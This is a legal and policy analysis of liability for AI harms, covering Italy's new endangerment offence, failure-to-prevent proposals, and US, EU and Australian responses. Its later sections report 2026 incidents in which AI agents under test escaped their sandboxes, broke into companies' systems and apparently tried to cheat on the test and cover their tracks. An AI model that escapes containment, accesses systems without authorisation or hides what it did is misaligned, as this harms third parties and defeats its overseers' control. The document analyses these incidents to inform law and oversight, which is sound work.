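The company's main defence is an organisational model, a set of internal rules and controls meant to prevent offences of the kind committed. If a senior manager committed the offence, the company must prove that it had adopted a suitable model and put it into practice before the offence, that an independent body supervised the model, and that the manager fraudulently evaded it. If a subordinate committed the offence, the prosecution must show that poor management or supervision made it possible, and an effective model defeats that claim. The rule for senior managers resembles the British failure-to-prevent offences, except that the underlying crime here is endangerment,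 which doesn't require actual harm.

The triage company has no such model. Adopting one on paper would not help much if the chief executive had decided to employ no reviewers. He would be carrying out company policy, so the company could hardly claim that he had evaded its controls.

Rinaldini advises companies to list the AI systems they build or use, classify each one and record the result. If none is high-risk, the company may need to do nothing more about this offence. If some are, it should assign responsibility for them, check their safeguards and keep evidence of the checks.

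The draft set the fine at 600 to 1,000 units. The court sets the value of each unit between €258 and €1,549 according to the company's finances, so the total would be between about €155,000 and €1.55 million. That is much less than the £30 million a year that reviewers cost in the earlier example. A court could also suspend or revoke licences and bar the company from public contracts, subsidies and advertising. For a consumer health app, a ban on advertising might do more damage than the fine.

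The government left out the heaviest of these bans, a ban on carrying on the business at all, because it considered that disproportionate. Meta had incorrectly told parliament that companies would face the full range. Its narrower complaint about the advertising ban is fairer, because a failure to supervise a medical system has little to do with advertising unless the company advertised the system as safe.

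### Compensation claims

The decree also makes it easier for injured people to sue. Its civil rules are separate from the offence and apply only where someone has suffered damage.

Under the draft, a claimant first had to present facts that made the claim plausible. The court could then order the company, or anyone else who held it, to disclose evidence of how the system worked, including logs, risk management records, technical documentation and information about human oversight. If the company refused, the court could treat the claimant's allegations as admitted after weighing the other evidence. A third party that refused could be fined €1,500 to €10,000.

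The court must also presume causation once the claimant proves a breach of the AI Act, although the company can rebut the presumption. The claimant must still prove fault where the law requires it. Complying with the Act does not by itself protect a company from a civil claim, but the court can take compliance into account.

If the woman in Bari had suffered lasting heart damage, she could sue in a court near her home and claim directly from the company's liability insurer, within the limits of the policy. She could also demand the records of human oversight. These rules go further than the EU's Product Liability Directive in one respect, because they cover those who use AI systems, such as ambulance services. The government drew on the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, which would have done something similar.

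The presumption of causation will be of little use for now because it requires a breach of the AI Act, and most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Disclosure does not depend on a breach, but until those duties apply, a company may truthfully answer that it has no risk management records.

### Is the standard too vague?

Meta mainly objects that nobody can know in advance which technical measures are "suitable". The draft referred to no technical standards, so judges would decide afterwards what a developer should have done, and might reach different conclusions about the same technology. Article 25 of the Italian constitution and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights require criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee what is forbidden. Meta argues that the offence fails this test, and that companies would respond by restricting the functions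 they offer in Italy.

The government answers that negligence is a crime only when it is gross. A company that reviews 1,000 answers a week when an expert would have preferred 3,000 does not meet that threshold. A charge of intent does not require gross negligence, but it fails if the manager sincerely believed the safeguards were adequate, because the manager then did not intentionally omit them. Together, these limits protect most companies that have made a serious attempt at oversight. The triage company has hired no reviewers, so it cannot object that the required number is unclear.

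Some uncertainty remains for firms that took some safety measures but not others, such as one that tested its system thoroughly before launch but stopped monitoring it afterwards. For these cases, Meta wanted the offence tied to Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, and to duties that specifically apply to the accused. It also wanted courts to use technical experts or defer to regulators. Experts would help, but they could not supply a standard that is missing from the law.

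A related objection is that there is no safe harbour. Meta says that a company could meet every requirement of the AI Act, obtain certification, put robust safeguards in place and still face prosecution. A conviction seems unlikely, because such a company would not have omitted anything. Meta also relies on the rule that compliance does not exclude liability, but in the draft that rule concerned civil claims. In a criminal trial, compliance with the AI Act would be good evidence against gross negligence, and Rinaldini thinks the Act's duties can serve as a benchmark.

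Still, the government could have given AI developers more protection. It says it took the concept of gross negligence from Article 590-sexies of the Penal Code, on medical treatment. That article protects doctors from punishment for lack of skill if they followed published guidelines that suited the patient's case. The government mentions no such protection for AI developers in its explanatory report. Once European technical standards exist, it could add one for developers who follow them, provided that the standard must suit the particular system, as guidelines must suit the patient's case.

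### Does the offence conflict with EU law?

The AI Act is meant to give companies one set of rules across the EU. Meta points out that the Act's penalties are administrative fines, and says negotiators chose this deliberately after three years of debate. A company might comply with the Act in the other 26 member states but face a criminal trial in Italy for the same conduct.

The Act does not rule out criminal penalties, however. Article 99 leaves member states to write rules on penalties and other enforcement measures, including non-monetary ones, and Meta acknowledges that they have discretion in criminal matters. Differences in punishment between member states are common in EU law. A company that ignored its oversight duties would be breaking the same rule everywhere but would face more severe consequences in Italy.

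The objection is stronger if Italian courts demand safeguards that the AI Act does not, because Italy would then be adding a duty to rules that are meant to be uniform. An Italian court could ask the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question. Limiting the offence to breaches of the AI Act, as Meta proposed, would remove most of the conflict, but managers could not commit the offence until the Act's relevant duties applied.

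### A crime that applies before the duties

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so the new offence took effect 14 months before the first of them applies. Meta raised this problem in the summer, before the decree became final.

How far the offence applies may depend on the word *previste* ("laid down" or "provided for"). In the draft that Meta quotes, the offence concerned technical measures *previste* for high-risk systems. A defence lawyer would say that these are the measures the AI Act requires, and that a manager cannot omit a measure before any law requires it. The lawyer might add that no system is legally high-risk until the Act's classification rules apply. On this reading, the offence has almost no effect until December 2027.

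A prosecutor would reply that the government could have delayed the offence but did not. The draft's transitional article referred to the AI Act's dates, but its heading limited it to police use of AI. The prosecutor could also point to duties in other rules, such as those on medical devices, which already require manufacturers to manage risks and monitor their products after sale. If the triage app is a medical device, those rules are probably the best basis for a case before 2027. If it is not, the defence argument looks stronger, because courts should resolve serious doubt about the scope of a crime in favour of the accused.

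The disagreement will continue past 2027 for older products because the AI Act exempts systems already on the market. If Article 437-bis only enforces the Act, the triage company's managers could avoid liability by leaving their system unchanged. If the article creates a separate duty, they have been at risk since 30 September 2026 and would be safer hiring reviewers than waiting for a court to decide which reading is right.

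A court may take some time to rule on the offence. The offence cannot apply to danger that arose and ended before it took effect. The early stages of criminal investigations in Italy are also secret, so the public may not hear of a first case until it is well advanced.

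## Proposals for a failure-to-prevent offence after the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI systems they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. No employee had told the systems to do this, and prosecutors had no offence that clearly applied. Slabe responded in August by proposing a failure-to-prevent offence, and over the next three months politicians in Florida, Washington and Canberra made their own proposals. Some other American proposals would instead limit what injured people can claim from companies that follow certain safety procedures.

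### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its models with reduced safeguards. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Some of them escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Slabe says these models were trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. OpenAI first disclosed the breach on 21 July, according to Richard Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*).

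Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later testified about the breach to a Senate subcommittee. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The breach prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. It found three intrusions that nobody had noticed, from test environments left unsealed because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

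An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* calls this a September hack. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June and says the government did not hear of it until September, which would explain the difference.

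Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller firm that depends on the rest of the industry. On 29 September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction against further unauthorised access and has not asked for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

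### The gap in hacking law

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). A person who broke into Hugging Face would know those facts, but OpenAI can say that none of its staff did. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present law.

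The privacy and cybersecurity lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees, at least about future cases. Kajunju argues that the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it, but that no company can say so after several incidents. This is a reasonable argument for recklessness but a weaker one for knowledge, because a manager can know that agents sometimes break out of tests without knowing that one is inside a particular company's network today.

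The new state AI statutes arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach, according to an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that Slabe cites. State attorneys general have used consumer-protection law instead. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August.

### Slabe's offence

Under Slabe's proposed offence, the prosecution must prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes using a system inside the company, so OpenAI could not argue that it had never released the agents. The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

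Slabe models his offence on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, but drops the human wrongdoer and replaces the underlying crime with harm, so nobody has to ask what an AI system intended. He calls the result a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed, and says that a prosecution would become a public trial of the company's safeguards.

As with the British workplace offence, the best argument for reversing the burden is that the company holds the evidence. Investigators from METR and the safety research group Redwood Research reconstructed much of the July breach, but METR has described how complex and expensive such investigations are. Prosecutors could hardly do the same for every suspected case. Under Slabe's offence, prosecutors would still have to establish what the system did and what harm followed, but the company would have to explain why its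 precautions had been good enough.

Slabe does not say how high the threshold of harm should be, though he accepts that the damage in these incidents was contained. If the law required losses of $10 million and a breach cost $2 million to repair, the court would never hear evidence about safeguards, however poor they were. The Medicare breach raises the same difficulty, since Information Age reports that the Australian prime minister called its direct effects minor. A threshold low enough to cover such cases would also cover many ordinary software accidents, and prosecutors would have to choose among them.

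On a literal reading, the second element also leaves out operators that deploy a system they did not develop. An ambulance service that licensed a triage system could not commit the offence, even if its dispatchers had ignored obvious errors for a year. Slabe is mainly concerned with the laboratories that build the most advanced models and usually deploy them too. A general law would need a separate rule for deployers, with precautions suited to what they control.

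### Treating the AI's conduct as the company's own

Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, would instead extend the American federal doctrine that holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. As Slabe summarises the proposal, Diamantis argues that the law wrongly assumes a company can act only through people. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, Diamantis would have courts treat the system's conduct as the company's, much as they would an employee's.

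Slabe thinks this is an elegant repair but prefers a new offence for three reasons. One is that the doctrine ignores precautions. It only attributes conduct to the company, so a firm with excellent safeguards is as guilty as a firm with none. Prosecutors can decline to charge the careful firm, and the federal sentencing guidelines give it credit, but neither affects its guilt. This is probably the best of his three reasons for anyone who wants the law to encourage oversight.

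He also objects that most crimes require a state of mind, which an AI system lacks. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. For example, if a company's agents had broken into twenty networks and the company kept running them unchanged, a court could infer that it was reckless about the next break-in. This approach works less well for a first incident, and a prosecutor may struggle to prove the pattern.

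The third reason is that prosecutors would not have to fit an AI system's behaviour into the definition of an existing crime. They would need to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system. This would be simpler, but Slabe's threshold would exclude some break-ins that Diamantis's approach could cover, because unauthorised access can be a crime even if it does little damage.

By contrast, treating the triage company's system as an employee would do little to make the company guilty. A nurse who wrongly tells a patient with a heart attack to rest has usually committed no crime, unless the mistake was extremely careless. Under Slabe's offence, the patient's death could be enough to make the company guilty, because the advice itself does not have to be criminal.

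### The triage company before anyone is hurt

The offence Slabe proposes follows design C, which requires harm. Even if the threshold were one death or serious injury, the triage company would not have committed it when its service told the woman having a heart attack to lie down, because her daughter called an ambulance in time.

A year later a man follows the same advice and dies. If the prosecution can prove that the advice materially contributed to his death, the company has almost no defence, because it took no precautions it could show a court. The law would then severely punish the company for a decision it made long before the death, and which was just as careless at the time.

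A higher threshold might prevent even that prosecution. On the earlier estimate, the service's advice might kill 100 patients a year. If the statute required ten deaths in a single incident, the company would never reach the threshold, because its patients die separately. Such a threshold suits a break-in or an explosion much better than a steady rate of bad advice.

There is also a good chance that nobody would connect the man's death with the service. His family may assume that his heart attack would have killed him anyway. Anthropic, by comparison, found its three intrusions only because it reviewed its records after another company's scandal. An operator that keeps no useful records and does no reviews is less likely to discover a harm that could lead to its own prosecution.

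Slabe would reply that the threat of conviction changes behaviour in advance, and at some companies it would. But a company that cared only about money would not spend £30 million on clinical reviewers to avoid a 10% chance each year of a £100 million fine, which would cost it £10 million a year on average.

Slabe does allow for earlier duties. He says regulatory law may impose strict liability for missing a reporting deadline or releasing a system without a required audit. He also thinks the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would help through its transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. But he regards such rules as a source of information and says only criminal law can mark conduct as wrongful. That argument also supports an earlier offence, because running a medical service for millions of people without checking its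 advice is already wrongful, for the reasons Duff gives about endangerment. British law has treated comparable conduct as criminal since 1974.

### Florida's plan for accomplices

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a proposal on 8 September. *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) reports that it covers companies with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation in April into AI's role in a shooting at Florida State University, and had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June for deceptive practices.

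The proposal builds on Florida's accomplice law, under which anyone who counsels or aids a crime is guilty of the crime itself. If a chatbot helped a user plan a murder, the company behind it could face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a suspension of its business. The proposal would also make companies criminally and civilly liable for failing to fix known loopholes. Uthmeier's office was still working on the text with legislators.

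The test of practical control is sensible because it places liability on whoever could have changed the system, whatever the contract calls them. The link with accomplice law is more awkward, because an accomplice normally has to intend that the crime succeed, and no AI company intends its customers to commit murder. Legislators would have to weaken that requirement considerably, and if they did so by basing liability on loopholes a company knew about, they would give companies another reason not to look for any.

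The proposed Florida law would also apply only if an AI system helped someone commit a crime. The triage company's system gives bad advice to ill people but does not help anyone commit a crime, so the law would not cover it even if a patient died.

### The senators' bill on AI agents

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced models. The chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, had announced a bill the day before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

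Hawley is working on the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democrat Chris Murphy. Reports differ on whether they had introduced it by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to.

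According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company or person would be liable for operating an agent knowing that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

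The rule for developers is the more demanding of the two. After the summer of 2026, any developer of advanced agents should know that such agents can hack, so the main question in most trials would be whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. This is close to Slabe's offence. The main difference appears to be the burden of proof. In 葉's summary, the lack of safeguards is part of the offence, so prosecutors would have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, using evidence that mostly belongs to the company.

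Because the rule for operators depends on what they know, it gives them a familiar incentive to avoid finding out. The word "recklessly" is also strange if it describes the agent, since Slabe and Ohm both note how hard it is to find a guilty mind in a machine. Roll Call's phrase "reckless deployment" correctly places the recklessness with the person who switched the agent on.

Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, would go further in some respects. He recommended strict liability for developers when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also recommended giving consumers a right to sue under the hacking statute. He saw a place for criminal law but warned that lawmakers had written the intent requirement for human offenders. Bailey is not sure that a special rule for AI agents would help, because hacking law is supposed to be neutral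 between technologies.

The bill's chances were uncertain. Other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China, and President Trump had just secured a voluntary safety commitment from AI executives that he called "morally binding".

Several other proposals were before Congress or on their way there:

- The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April, before the hacking incidents, according to Josh Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).
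- Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October. It is a civil measure.
- Representative Ro Khanna published a plan for certifying new models, with liability and criminal penalties for companies, according to Semafor.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives a maximum penalty of $20 million per violation.

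Of these, only the Kill Switch Act clearly provides for action before harm. Ted Lieu's office says the Act would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, which leaves out the triage company's small model. The Act would also give the government the power to stop a system. A federal department could use that power against a danger it knew about, but it would normally learn of one from the company, so someone at the company would still have to watch for dangers.

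### Australia's standards and its possible offence

On 10 November the Australian government confirmed that it would legislate safety standards for companies with the most advanced AI. These companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. A company could break these rules without harming anyone, so the rules follow design A.

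A day later it emerged that the government was also considering criminal offences. One option is a failure-to-prevent offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to stop their model's harmful conduct. Another is criminal penalties for serious breaches of the new standards. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the Medicare breach had exposed a gap in the law, and that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

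Either offence would have precedents in Australia, which has had an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery since 2024. As a policy adviser there, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, under which an officer can go to prison for up to 25 years if negligence causes a death.

The option of punishing breaches of the standards has attracted less attention than the failure-to-prevent offence, but it is closer to endangerment liability. If the standards required a company to monitor its agents and it employed nobody to do so, a prosecutor could act before any agent had broken into anything. This depends on what counts as a serious breach, because if a breach is serious only when it causes damage, the two offences would cover nearly the same cases.

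In *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), the criminal lawyer Avinash Singh describes the gap as AI causing harm "without human intent or negligence". But a company that was not negligent would usually have taken reasonable steps, so it should escape conviction under the proposed offence too. The offence would be more useful against a company that was careless as an organisation, when prosecutors cannot show which employee's carelessness let the agent escape.

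Michael Duffy, an associate professor at Monash University, thinks both criminal and civil law should have a role, but expects it to be hard to prove fault and to work out whether a harm was foreseeable. Slabe's proposal to reverse the burden of proof would partly address this by requiring the company to show that its steps were reasonable. A failure to consider an obvious danger would count against the company. The prosecution would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Dynamic Business does not say which side would carry the burden under the government's option.

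Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks civil penalties will be "much more useful". He compares them with workplace-safety law, under which he says unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. The comparison is loose, because most Australian workplace-safety statutes make even the lesser breach an offence, usually punished with a fine. But his practical point seems right. A civil regulator generally has to meet a lower standard of proof and can bring many modest cases, and companies learn more about what is expected of them from twenty of those than from one trial. Criminal charges would then be reserved for companies that knew their agents were escaping and kept running them.

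The standards would apply only to companies with frontier models, which are among the most capable. Angela Colantuono, who runs the software company SAP in Australia and New Zealand, complained that this debate has taken attention away from the AI already running inside businesses and government agencies. SAP sells such systems, so it has an interest in how the government treats them, but the triage company illustrates her point. Its model is small and specialised, so the Australian standards would probably not require the company to hire any reviewers.

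### Whether Australia would be first

Dynamic Business describes the Australian offence as a world first, although Italy's Article 437-bis had taken effect six weeks before the Australian announcement. The claim is defensible only in the narrow sense that no country appears to have an offence under which a company can be convicted when a model acts harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

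| | Italy, Article 437-bis | Australia, possible failure-to-prevent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 30 September | Under consideration |
| What has to happen | Concrete danger to life, safety or state security | Harmful conduct by a model |
| Systems covered | High-risk systems, as the EU AI Act defines them | Models of AI companies; details not settled |
| Who commits the offence | An individual, with separate sanctions for the company | The company |
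| Fault | Intent or gross negligence | No reasonable steps |

The two offences would cover different cases. OpenAI's agents were experimental and had no high-risk purpose under the EU AI Act, and a breach of a statistics portal does not normally endanger lives. Italian prosecutors would therefore have trouble using Article 437-bis against a breach like the one that led to Australia's proposal. They would have a better chance against the triage company, if its service counts as high-risk, because they could act once a patient had been in danger. The Australian offence might apply only after the advice had done harm, and perhaps not even then if the government limits it to the most advanced models.

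### Proposals to limit liability

These politicians wanted to add liability, but Illinois bill SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, would restrict lawsuits against developers over "critical harms". According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), these include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing.

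A developer qualifies for protection only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and has published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April, saying it would reduce the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would lapse if Congress passed overlapping legislation.

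Suppose a developer publishes its reports but tests a new model too quickly and misses a flaw that helps a terrorist kill 200 people. The developer was negligent but not reckless, because it did not know of the flaw. Under SB 3444, the victims' families could not recover damages from it. Under Slabe's offence, the developer would have to prove its precautions were reasonable, and its hasty testing would probably lead to a conviction.

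The bill offers a weak safe harbour. A court can easily check whether a company has published a report, but publishing a report does not prevent accidents. As Tech Newsday describes the conditions, a developer need not show that anyone followed the procedures in the report or could stop the model. By excluding liability for ordinary negligence, the bill would also remove much of the financial incentive to look for flaws in the cases where the harm is greatest. Limited assets already weaken that incentive, as Shavell argues, because a developer expects to pay for only part of a disaster.

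Other proposals would require more of developers in return for protection. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary system of private oversight. The government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers, and certification would protect a developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. California's SB 813, introduced the same year, was based on a similar idea.

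Supporters expect private bodies to hire technical experts more easily than a government agency can, and to revise their standards faster than a legislature. A company that joins also knows in advance what it has to do, which would answer Meta's complaint that the Italian offence is vague. The main danger is that developers would choose the least demanding body. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The government could withdraw a lax body's licence, but it would need enough expertise to recognise that the body was lax.

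Membership is voluntary, so a company's decision to join also depends on how much liability it expects if it stays out. If a certifier required the triage company to employ clinical reviewers, certification would cost the company at least £30 million a year. A company that expects to pay £5 million a year in damages would stay out and continue without oversight. The most careless operators, those that keep no records and whose victims rarely sue, would have the least reason to join.

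A failure-to-prevent offence could make joining a certification scheme more attractive, since a certificate would help a company prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. Legislators would have to decide whether to treat the certificate as a complete defence or only as evidence. With a complete defence, a company that passed its inspection in January and dismissed its reviewers in March would stay protected until the next inspection. If the certificate were only evidence, the company would have to explain the dismissals to the court.

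## Why cases are hard to bring

A regulator cannot penalise a company for having no oversight programme until it learns that the programme is missing. It must also show that the law covers the company, prove what went wrong, and have the staff and legal power to act. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 raised most of these difficulties at once.

### Learning that a programme is missing

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI then published an account, but it may have had no duty under state law to tell anyone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which does not apply until January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315.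 All three define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find the first two conditions arguable. The agents got around their restrictions, but perhaps only because they tried every way of solving the task. The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED reads the exception for tests more broadly, as covering OpenAI's test, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better.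 They consider the third condition the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial loss and injured no one.

The EU AI Act creates a duty to report serious incidents with the most powerful models, but it does not clearly define how serious an incident must be. The deadlines include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It filed no formal report about an incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers revealed the May incident in September. OpenAI says its agents did harmless tasks on RubyGems, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. *The EU AI Act Mandates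 AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future breaches may not be.

The triage company reads no complaints, so it would know of nothing to report even under a wider definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena also propose regular reports, which would help more. If the company had to state each year who reviews its answers and how many they checked, it would have to admit that nobody reviews them, or lie. A false statement to a regulator is usually easier to prove than a careless omission. Arnold and Llerena add that the law must set minimum requirements for risk assessments, because a company that reports only what its assessments find can avoid reporting by assessing very little.

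Regular reports would take up careful companies' time and put trade secrets at risk. To limit these problems, Arnold and Llerena suggest confidentiality rules, anonymous summaries and a short first notice with details later. Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, which, according to Faegre Drinker, requires independent auditors to check whether developers of the most advanced models keep their own safety commitments. An auditor can find an empty safety department before any incident, but audits are expensive and few people are qualified to do them.

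### Employees who report

Employees often know about a missing programme long before a regulator does. SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in another department who notices that the safety team has gone must rely on more general employment law.

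European protection covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has set up a confidential reporting tool and may interview company staff during investigations. But the protection depends on a breach of EU law, and until the high-risk duties begin, an employee of the triage company who reports that it has no reviewers may not be reporting a breach of the AI Act.

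Legislators could protect anyone who reports a serious danger in good faith, even if the company has broken no rule. They could also pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases where these exceed $1 million. Rewards would also bring in many weak tips that staff would have to review.

### Which company is the operator

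Suppose one company publishes a general-purpose model, a software firm adapts it for triage, a cloud company hosts it and a hospital group uses it. If the system misses a heart attack, the software firm may blame the model, the model's developer may blame the adaptation, and the hospital group may say it trusted both. The cloud company may be the only one with complete logs, although it had no control over how the system works.

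Under the AI Act, the software firm would normally be the provider and the hospital group the deployer. The hospital group becomes a provider too if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The host is normally neither. The model's developer has separate duties, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains when a company that modifies a model takes them over. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing power, so it can fall below this threshold.

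A legislature could make the company whose name the user sees responsible by default. That company would have to use contracts to secure access to logs and help from its suppliers. The regulator would know whom to approach first, but a hospital offering a system under its own name might pay for faults it could not see, and a large supplier can refuse a small customer's terms. The rule suits regulatory fines better than prison sentences, because nobody should go to prison for a failure that only someone else could have prevented.

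Open-weight models are harder to deal with because the developer cannot monitor, update or recall copies that other people have downloaded. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* notes that the White House's voluntary review of new models excludes open-weight models (Coleman, 2026). The duty to supervise can only fall on whoever runs the copy, and a regulator is unlikely to find someone who runs it on a private computer. The most practical remedy is a duty to test the model before release, including with its safeguards removed. If developers respond by keeping their weights private, researchers lose access, and so do hospitals that want to run a model without sending patient data elsewhere.

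### Models that are still being tested

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's disclosure in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. This incident, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, raised the question of whether the AI Act applies before a model is on the market.

In October the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in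 January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The lawyer Barry Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it escaped from a test. A Commission official answered that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, though not to the test. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews).

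The virus comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but Scannell's reading of the current text is better. A virus is just as dangerous whether or not its owner meant to sell it, whereas whether the Act applies depends on sale or use. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data outside a laboratory. OpenAI had planned a closed test, so its agents' escape does not fit that definition well.

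The Commission has a stronger argument if the company was already using the model for its own work. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a paper from the evaluation group Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) points out that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. He concludes that internal use is arguably covered but testing before internal use arguably isn't. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly by comparison with EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research more lightly only when it involves small quantities under controlled conditions. It would be hard to argue that an agent inside another company's network is under controlled conditions.

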